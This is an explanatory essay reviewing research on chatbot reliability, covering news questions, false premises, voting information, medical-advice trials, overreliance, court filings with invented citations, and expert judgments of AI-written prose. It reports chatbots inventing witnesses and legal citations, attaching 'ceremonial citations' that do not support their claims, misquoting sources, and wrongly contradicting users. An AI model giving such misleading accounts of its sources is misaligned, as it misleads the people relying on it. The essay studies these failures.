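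Part of Hindi's gap comes from the test itself. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots handled less well in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages more than it would in India. But Hindi trailed the other languages even on the same topic. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all came within about 2.5 points of English, so search can work nearly as well in other languages as it does in English.

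### A false detail in the question

The questions so far described the news correctly, but people misremember names and confuse events. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues therefore changed one detail in each of a set of English news questions and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The figure in the BBC article, 53%, came from the Center for Progressive Reform.

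The four chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% with the original facts. The table shows how each chatbot did on 100 altered questions. A chatbot counted as detecting the false detail if it pointed out or corrected that detail in its reasoning.

| Chatbot | Detected the false detail | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
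| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did little better than random guessing among six options, which would get about 17% right. The scoring is strict, though. A user who was told 53% would have the right number but the wrong idea of who had calculated it. Other cases were worse. One altered question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the tempting answer was the BBC's description of the nine people who had died. That option listed six friends and three guides, so adding them up would have been enough to raise suspicion.

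On at least 32 of the 100 questions, Claude detected the false detail but still chose a wrong option. In a conversation, it could have told the user about the false detail without having to pick an option, so its score of 46% may understate how useful its answers would have been. On at least 11 questions, Grok chose the right option without pointing out the false detail, so a user would get a correct answer but might go on believing the false detail.

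De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) found much less of a problem in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, which tested six chatbots with leading questions about disputed claims in US elections, such as voting by noncitizens. The chatbots refuted most of the claims, and none affirmed more than 4%. This is probably because the claims have circulated for years, so a search finds plenty of pages that refute them. No such pages exist for a small mistake that a user has just made about that day's news. A chatbot is therefore probably more reliable when a user asks about a well-known rumour than when a user gets a name slightly wrong. The election test also came four months later and used newer models, which may explain some of the difference in results.

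### Journalists judge whole answers

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists judged 45% of chatbot answers about news to have at least one significant issue. This is the best-known figure on chatbots and news, and it is much worse than any in the ordinary Stanford test. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, conducted the study with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected more than 3,000 answers, including those to local questions. The main results cover 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions, all of which members of the public had asked.

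The journalists checked whether the facts and quotations were accurate and whether the cited sources supported the claims. They also looked for opinion presented as fact, slant that wasn't in the source, and missing context. Significant issues with sourcing were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). An answer could have more than one kind of issue, so these shares add up to more than the 45% of answers that had at least one.

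Gemini raised the overall figure. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots, which averaged about 34%. The difference was mostly due to sourcing. All four chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22% of answers.

Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll changes from day to day, and a chatbot that combines articles from different dates can easily report an old one. Several chatbots named Pope Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

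Chatbots also contradicted users who were right. Two astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station after a spacecraft malfunction. When Gemini was asked in Finnish and in Portuguese why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film. A chatbot that rejects more of what users tell it is therefore not always more accurate.

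### Why 12% and 45% can both be right

In the Stanford test, 12% of answers were wrong when the questions came with options, and 29% to 30% were wrong when they didn't. In the EBU study, 45% of answers had a significant issue, including some in which every fact was right but the link led nowhere useful. The EBU measure closest to a wrong answer in the Stanford test is a significant issue with accuracy, which 20% of answers had. That is between the Stanford rates with and without options.

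The remaining difference could go either way. A Stanford question asked for one fact, while a typical answer in the EBU study contained several, and a single bad one could be enough for a significant issue. But the journalists could also overlook a small mistake or rate it as a lesser issue, whereas the Stanford test gave no credit for an answer that was nearly right. (With lesser issues included, 81% of the EBU answers had a problem of some kind.)

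The models also differed, since the EBU tested the free versions available in mid-2025 and most of the models in the Stanford test of February 2026 were newer. Chatbots had already been improving between December 2024 and mid-2025. In the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237) over that period, even though three of the four products in the first round were paid versions.

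There seems to have been no new round in 2026. When the EBU called for stricter rules on AI and news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the figures from October 2025. Those figures are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make with news, but a poor estimate of how often current chatbots make them. The journalists also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. That is no reason to dismiss their judgements, but deciding whether an issue is "significant" involves more opinion than checking a date.

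### What a citation is worth

In the EBU study, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page for readers to check, and 54% made claims about their sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that didn't include CBC News. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini could satisfy that request by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. But the other three chatbots were given the same request and made wrong or unverifiable claims about sources in at most 4% of answers.

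Some links went to pages that didn't exist, and others went to real but irrelevant pages. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked why the Gulf of Mexico had a new name in the United States, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages and used three. The rest included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look researched without supporting its claims.

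The number of citations is also a poor guide to accuracy. In the Stanford test, GPT-5 cited a page in nearly every answer and came fifth out of six, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and came third. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a connection, but a user can't assume that the product with the most links makes the fewest errors. (Links may still make people trust an answer more, which is a separate matter.)

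A chatbot can answer correctly without citing the original report. On questions that all came from BBC articles, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude and GPT-5 almost never did. Claude still got 90% of the questions right by finding the same facts elsewhere. Suzgun and colleagues think these citation rates probably reflect how far each company respects the BBC's restrictions as much as how well its chatbot searches.

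### Summarising a document

When a user pastes in a report and asks for a summary, the chatbot doesn't have to search, so errors can only come from the writing or from references to particular passages. The Stanford test suggests that summaries should be very reliable, since misreadings of the right source made up only 0.4% of answers, but when the lawyer in New Mexico supplied a trial transcript, the chatbot invented witnesses.

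One difference is that the Stanford questions asked for a single detail, while a summary makes many statements. If 1% of statements have no support in the document, and these errors are independent, a summary with 20 statements will contain at least one unsupported statement about 18% of the time. Either the 1% of statements or the 18% of summaries could be reported as the system's hallucination rate, but someone about to file a summary in court needs to know the share of summaries that contain an error.

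In many cases in the EBU study, the chatbot had a correct source but changed its meaning when rephrasing or condensing it. Gemini stated that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. The answer keeps nearly all the words but gets the relation between them wrong, so a reader who skims the source for "fentanyl" and "tariffs" might think it confirms the answer.

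Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant issue with it. A union leader had told the BBC that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted the leader as talking about "drastic pay reductions". Without the quotation marks, this would have been an acceptable paraphrase. Quotations are particularly risky because a model that generates likely text can produce a plausible version of a sentence as easily as the exact one. Anyone who wants to reuse a quotation therefore has to compare it with the original word by word.

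A summary can match its source and still mislead if the source is out of date. When asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006, almost 20 years earlier. A test that only compares a summary with its source would count this answer as correct.

### When and how to vote

Voting rules combine several of these problems because they differ between US states, change between elections, and stay on the web in old versions. Questions about them also have clear right answers, and a voter who follows a wrong answer may lose the chance to vote.

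In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products with questions taken from Google's search suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Wrong or outdated facts appeared in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

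De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had run a similar test in June. Besides the leading questions, they asked 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, close to the October figure. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. Another 16% of answers were correct but incomplete.

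For a voter, the combined figure of 29%, which includes incomplete answers, is more relevant than the 12% that the researchers treat as answers that could seriously mislead (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The researchers counted an answer as incomplete if it left out a required step and someone who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected as a result. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, and the other four to between 61% and 66%.

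The figures probably overstate the risk for an average American voter. The researchers chose states with recent changes or disputes, where outdated information does the most harm. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack election safeguards found in the companies' consumer products.

In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers dropped from 71% to 55%, and outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% to 18%. In the October test, chatbots refused, returned an error message or gave no answer to 32% of Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

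Omissions may now be a bigger problem than errors. States United, an organisation that works on elections, found in its own research that chatbots' answers to voters' questions had become more technically accurate but often left out information or failed to direct voters to official sources. Users are less likely to notice a missing deadline than a wrong one, because there is nothing in the text to check.

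A test of four chatbots by the company Forum AI shows most clearly how much the error rate depends on what counts as wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Someone who heard only the 90% figure would wrongly think that chatbots almost never get an election question right.

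### Error rates by task

The studies in this table used different questions, models and standards, so the rates can't show which task is hardest. For comparison, the row on answering from memory gives the result of the top-scoring model on the AA-Omniscience benchmark.

| Task | Test | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions from memory | AA-Omniscience 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | Wrong answer, out of all questions | about 12% |
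| Same-day news with five options | Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Wrong option or unreadable answer | 12% on average, 4% to 31% by chatbot |
| Same-day news without options | Suzgun and colleagues, April 2026 | Answer not equivalent to the reference | 29% to 30% |
| News questions with a false detail | Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Wrong option out of six | 30% to 81% by chatbot |
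| Open questions about news | EBU, May and June 2025 | Significant issue with accuracy | 20% |
| Open questions about news | EBU, May and June 2025 | Any significant issue, including sources and context | 45% |
| Quoting a source | EBU, May and June 2025 | Significant issue with a quotation, out of answers that had one | 12% |
| How to vote, in English | de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Outdated or wrong information | 12% |
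| How to vote, in English | de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Outdated, wrong or incomplete information | 29% |
| How to vote | Gardner, October 2026 | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 14% |
| Questions about elections | Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |

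## What happens when people act on chatbot answers

Error rates describe what a chatbot writes. To benefit from it, people also have to explain their problem, pick out the useful part of the reply and decide what to do. They can go wrong at any of these steps even when the chatbot can answer well, so the results people get have to be measured separately from the chatbot's test score.

### The same models with and without users

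Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured both quantities on the same medical cases. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read scenarios written as if the reader had a health problem. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the best response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

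Three groups each used a chatbot running one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
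|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | higher than chatbot users, but under about 48% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The control group's 48% is calculated from its odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot users' 34.5% corresponds to odds of 0.53, and 1.76 times that is 0.93, or 48%.

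In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group was significantly better than chatbot users at naming the condition, but chatbot users did about as well as everyone else at deciding what to do. Across all the groups, only about 43% of these decisions were right, and people tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. The study's summary says people are better off with online searches or their own judgement, which is true only of naming the condition.

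The drop from about 95% to under 34.5% may also exaggerate the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that gives a longer list has more chances of a match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice between five responses is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one. On that task the models alone averaged 56.3%, at least 12 points more than their users, though the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

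### Where the right answers got lost

Some of the loss came from the chatbots mentioning a relevant condition less often in conversation with participants than when they had the whole scenario. GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, which is 18 to 32 percentage points lower.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Participants added symptoms later in seven of the 16, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest other causes. Doctors avoid these problems by interviewing patients, who may not know which symptoms matter.

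The models also misled people who had provided enough information. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One chatbot recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency line, although the participants were in the UK.

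The rest of the loss came after the chatbot had made its suggestions. It mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants' choices added less than five percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues measured the same weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with trivia and exam questions, but here a wrong choice could keep someone who needs hospital care at home.

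A simple formula shows how much each loss matters. Let $s$ be the share of conversations in which the chatbot mentions a relevant condition, $k$ the share of those in which the user's final answer includes one, and $g$ the share of the other conversations in which the user names one anyway. The share of users who get it right is

$$r = s\,k + (1-s)\,g$$

For GPT-4o, $s$ is 0.657 and $r$ is below 0.345. Even if nobody ever found a condition without the chatbot's help, so that $g$ is 0, $k$ can't be more than 0.345/0.657, or about 53%. Users therefore lost a relevant suggestion nearly half the time or more. Suppose a better chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, and people went on choosing as they did. At most 53% of them would name one, which is hardly better than the control group could have done with a search engine. (The chatbot's 65.7% has a margin of error of about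 six points, so these are rough figures.)

Some participants noticed a mistake and steered the chatbot away from it, and one seems to have withheld information on purpose to test its suggestions. In the 2024 trial with GPT-4, physicians also lost much of the benefit, so medical training doesn't remove the problem.

### Why tests without people miss this

Developers usually test medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from a US licensing-exam benchmark on the same conditions as their scenarios, and compared each model's score with its users' results. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Exam questions already contain the relevant facts in medical language, and no patient has to interpret the reply.

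A more realistic test has a second language model play the patient. When GPT-4o took this role, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the people, and chose the best response 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best response or none did. The simulated results for naming conditions had no relationship with the human ones, so a developer couldn't have used them even to identify the scenarios people would struggle with.

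### A system that asks its own questions

All three models in this trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but leave open whether users would do better with them or the gap would grow. Some recent systems address one cause of the gap by choosing which questions to ask.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for a system of this kind, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a program that makes one or more language models act as a panel of doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system first selects questions about the patient's history and identifies which physical examination findings matter. It then orders tests, reviews the results, and orders more tests if needed, updating its list of possible diagnoses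 as it goes.

Microsoft's researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a separate set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
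| Complex cases, physicians without them | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists working alone. Specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle cases this complex, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report on the study. The 47-point lead on the complex cases is therefore a poor estimate of what a hospital would gain. The 33-point lead on emergency cases is more relevant to ordinary care. The system did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from the stronger models rather than the orchestrator.

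MAI-DxO shows that a system can start with little information and collect most of what it needs by asking questions. Leaving out a symptom would then matter less, which means a higher $s$ in the formula. But the study used simulated cases instead of patients. A case file gives the recorded answer to every question, while a frightened person may misunderstand the question or forget when the pain started. The study also didn't measure $k$, because the system gave the final diagnosis itself and nobody had to choose among its suggestions or decide whether to believe it.

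Success at asking questions may not carry over to every part of medicine either. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with clinicians in simulated psychiatric interviews. The expert clinicians scored 4.25 for professionalism in interviewing, against 3.72 for the best model, because they gathered information more efficiently. The models scored higher for expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. Medical trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on objective measures of competence, though specialised models aren't necessarily the strongest available.

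Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested a reasoning model from OpenAI on real patients' cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis at three points, from arrival in the emergency department to admission. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model didn't have to get the facts from them.

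Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. Microsoft has not announced a start date. The study can show whether MAI-DxO's questions work with real people, but comparing the system's assessment with a doctor's would not show what patients do after reading it.

### How overreliance shows in behaviour

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did on screen, because a final answer shows that someone accepted an error but not how it happened. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities and 22 years old on average, worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make plausible mistakes.

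Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks. In the first, a quiz, they ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot recommended a wrong order and defended it, for example by claiming that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. In the second, they summarised a 700-word science article, and the chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen using chatbot advice that contained 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices.

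For the summary and the trip, the measure of overreliance was the share of planted errors left in the participant's final text. For the quiz, it was how much worse the ranking was with the chatbot than without it. The researchers then cut the records of clicks, scrolling, typing and copying into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, and had a program group similar stretches together. Five patterns stood out:

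| Behaviour | Task | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting long passages five or six times a minute without editing them | Trip | High |
| Reading the task carefully before turning to the chatbot | Summary, trip | Low |
| Going back to the chatbot for each item instead of reading its answer once and finishing alone | Quiz | High |
| Moving large blocks of text instead of correcting words and phrases | Summary | High |
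| Pausing, questioning the chatbot and then accepting its answer | Quiz | High |

The two patterns that involve copying are less informative than they look, because anyone who pastes the chatbot's text unchanged keeps every error in it, and their score depends almost entirely on the chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot were nearly always right, copying could be a sensible way to save time.

In the last pattern, which only nine participants showed, people noticed that something was wrong and questioned the chatbot itself about it. Some typed follow-up questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant who had argued with the chatbot reported afterwards that "it convinced me". It was sensible to doubt the answer, but asking the chatbot again was of little help because the researchers had told it to justify its mistakes. A current chatbot might correct itself when challenged,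 but users can't count on that.

Reading the task first seems to protect people from overreliance by giving them something to compare the answer with. Several participants with low overreliance described having a rough outline or an idea of their own before they used the chatbot. The data don't establish that this caused their better results. People who read the instructions may have been more motivated or less hurried, and each pattern appeared in only one or two of the tasks. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

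### Doubting, checking and relying

The participants who argued with the chatbot were sceptical but relied on it anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) argues that research often blurs the distinction between scepticism and reliance. The review covers chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer service or a hospital's assistant, but takes most of its evidence from other settings because field studies are rare. It defines scepticism as recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and verification as comparing the answer with another source. Both may come before reliance, but are separate from it. A user can try to verify an answer and still miss the error. For example, a traveller who doubts what an airline's chatbot says about refunds may check it against an outdated page that repeats the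 mistake.

Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review measure reliance, but by the review's classification, only six deal with verification and two with scepticism. So when a warning fails to reduce reliance, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and found nothing. In one experiment in the review, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general, but a specific piece of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

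People probably do little checking of answers from an organisation's chatbot, because they are trying to change a booking or find a product and may assume that the organisation has already checked the answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the company responsible. A customer could have found the contradiction by comparing the two pages, but few people check a company's website for consistency.

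Blanchard and colleagues also note that no study they reviewed varied the subject matter within one experiment, so it is unknown whether people check an answer about a medicine more carefully than one about a restaurant. The trial with the medical scenarios can't answer this question because it included no other subjects for comparison.

### Judging one's own work afterwards

The available evidence suggests that people who don't check a chatbot's answers often don't realise later that their work isn't very good. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

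People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. On tests like this, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but that pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Perhaps everyone was partly estimating the chatbot's performance instead of their own, and had about equally little information for doing so. The three-point gain is less certain than the overestimate because it relies on a comparison population from earlier research, while the overestimate compares each person's guess with that person's score.

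Other experiments have found similar results. In one described by Blanchard and colleagues, people chose between cars using either conventional search or a search tool based on a language model. Those who used the language model tool reported a more satisfying experience, even when their decisions were less accurate. In another, 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with a language model's advice, and under some conditions they became more confident after relying on it badly. Satisfaction and confidence are therefore not good signs that someone has used a chatbot well, though they are the easiest measures for companies to collect.

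In a survey of knowledge workers covered by the same review, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. This is consistent with the findings about participants who formed an idea of the answer first. But the workers were describing their own thinking, and people who misjudge their scores may also misjudge how critically they think.

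### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can check in a few minutes whether a court decision cited by a chatbot exists, and they have a professional duty to do so, whereas patients and students may lack the knowledge to catch an error. Many lawyers have still filed material they hadn't checked, including Stephen Aarons of New Mexico, whose brief contained invented witnesses.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the best-known cases, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in June 2023 for citing decisions that an AI had made up. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a lawyer submitted citations invented by ChatGPT in a child custody dispute, and a British Columbia court ordered her to pay costs and review all of her files. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered counsel to explain why she should not be held in contempt. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the courts treated these filings as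 failures by the lawyers to verify their work, not as excusable errors by a tool.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases, which contained 1,434 from around the world on 14 May 2026. People who represent themselves in court also file invented citations, so not all the cases involve trained professionals. But many date from long after *Mata v. Avianca* had made the risk famous, which shows that knowing about hallucinations doesn't reliably lead people to check.

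The count can't show how common the problem is. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers removed before filing. Nobody records which filings involved a chatbot, so the rate can't be calculated either. For example, 1,434 would be 1.4% of a hypothetical 100,000 documents written with AI, but 0.014% of 10 million.

The number of court cases involving citations invented by AI can rise without lawyers getting more careless. If four times as many filings involve AI and the share of those with invented citations halves, the number of cases still doubles. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, which would increase the count even if the filings stayed the same.

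Comparing law with other professions is equally risky, because law has so many documented cases partly because its errors are unusually easy to discover. Opposing lawyers have every reason to find fault with a court filing, and a judge then describes the error in a public decision. An invented source in a consultant's report or an internal memo may never be read by anyone looking for errors. The lack of a similar database for other professions is therefore no evidence that their members check more.

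## How good chatbot writing is, and who judges it so

The same story can move one reader and bore another, whereas a court decision that a chatbot made up is false for everyone. AI fiction can win one comparison and lose the next, depending on who judges it and what they are asked.

### Measuring quality without an answer key

In a blind pairwise choice, a judge reads two texts without knowing who wrote them and picks the better one. Most people find this easy, but the result only ranks the two texts, so a model that beats a poor writer may still write badly. With a rating scale, the judge instead gives each text a score, for example from 1 to 5 for coherence. The scores show how large a difference is, though judges who think equally well of a text may score it differently.

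In a 2024 study, critics and writers judged each of 48 short stories using a rubric of 14 yes-or-no tests. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from one-sentence plots. The AI stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' stories, according to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026). A rubric shows why experts reject a story, but it doesn't measure qualities that its tests leave out.

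Automatic scores need no human judge. Some programs measure a feature of the text, such as how predictable its words are. Others use a language model to rate the text. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), for instance, prompts Claude Opus 4.7 to give a single creativity score out of 100 based on four criteria, including originality. This is cheap and fast, but the score is useful only if it agrees with what readers think.

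### Trained writers against three models

Experts and ordinary readers have often judged different texts, which makes their verdicts hard to compare. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had both groups judge the same texts. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami. For each author, three writers each wrote an excerpt of 200 to 450 words, working from 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt.

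Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and samples. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

The 28 writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 college-educated lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges compared each human excerpt with an AI one, without knowing which was which. They chose which was better written and, separately, which was closer to the real author's style, and the majority decided. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI excerpt.

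| Question | How the model learned the style | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better writing | Prompt only | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Better writing | Fine-tuning | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer to the author's style | Prompt only | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer to the author's style | Fine-tuning | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. According to the study's summary, lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, but this overstates the result for the prompted excerpts. Lay judges chose the AI writing in 56% of those 150 pairs, a difference from an even split that could easily be due to chance, and they slightly preferred the human writers' style.

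A companion paper with 516 general readers, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), did find a clear lay preference for the quality of prompted AI writing. Readers chose the AI excerpt about 57% of the time. The paper reports this modest lead as an odds ratio of 1.82, which is the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt (57 to 43) divided by the odds that a reader picks the human one (43 to 57). That figure can be misread as meaning that readers chose the AI nearly twice as often.

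Majority voting also makes experts' preferences look stronger than they are in individual judgements. Converting the companion paper's odds ratios in the same way shows that individual experts chose the human excerpt in about 73% of their judgements of prompted writing, compared with 82.7% for the majorities. After the AI was fine-tuned, individual experts chose its excerpt in 58% of their judgements.

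General readers are even less predictable. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On the quality of prompted excerpts, agreement was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. General readers slightly preferred AI writing on average, but knowing one reader's preference would hardly help predict another's.

### Which result applies to a chatbot

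The prompted condition resembles an ordinary chatbot, but few people paste in 20 samples and a description of the style. Someone who types "write me a story in the style of Alice Munro" probably gets something weaker than the excerpts that experts rejected five times out of six. Fine-tuning required 583 times as much text per author on average. Its median cost was $81 per author, including the generated text, so a publisher could afford it, but chatbot users don't get a fine-tuned model by asking for a style.

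The effect of fine-tuning is clearest for GPT-4o, the only model the researchers tested both with and without it. Experts preferred its excerpts in 12% of comparisons when it had only a prompt, and about five times as often after fine-tuning. The poor result with only a prompt therefore came from a learned default style that experts disliked, not from an inability to write well. Training on one author's books replaced that style.

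Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute much of the change to clichés and other quirks of AI prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher Pangram's confidence that AI had written a prompted excerpt, the less experts liked it, while general readers didn't rate such excerpts lower. But the quirks the researchers measured, mainly clichés, accounted for only 16% of the link between detectability and the experts' dislike.

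The comparison has other limits as a test of AI against good writers. The human writers were paid to imitate other authors, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that these writers may not be especially good at imitation. No judge chose between the AI's imitation of Atwood and Atwood's own writing. The instructions supplied the events of each passage, so the models didn't have to invent a plot, and they didn't have to sustain one beyond 450 words.

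### How the writers reacted

A few weeks later, 21 of the writers discussed the results in hour-long interviews. Many had expected to recognise AI writing. One called herself "pretty horrified" and said she had thought she was better at telling the difference. Another "didn't think that it had progressed to that level of sophistication". A writer who had felt confident about imitating Roxane Gay began to doubt her own grasp of language.

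Others re-examined how they had judged. One worried about having looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier excerpt over the more distinctive one. Some attributed the AI's success to the amount of text it had learned from, or said the value of writing lies in more than the finished text. One of them said that writing is a way of thinking, and that a machine that supplies the text removes the part that matters to the writer. That may well be true, but it is an argument for writing, and it doesn't make the AI excerpt any worse for someone who only reads it.

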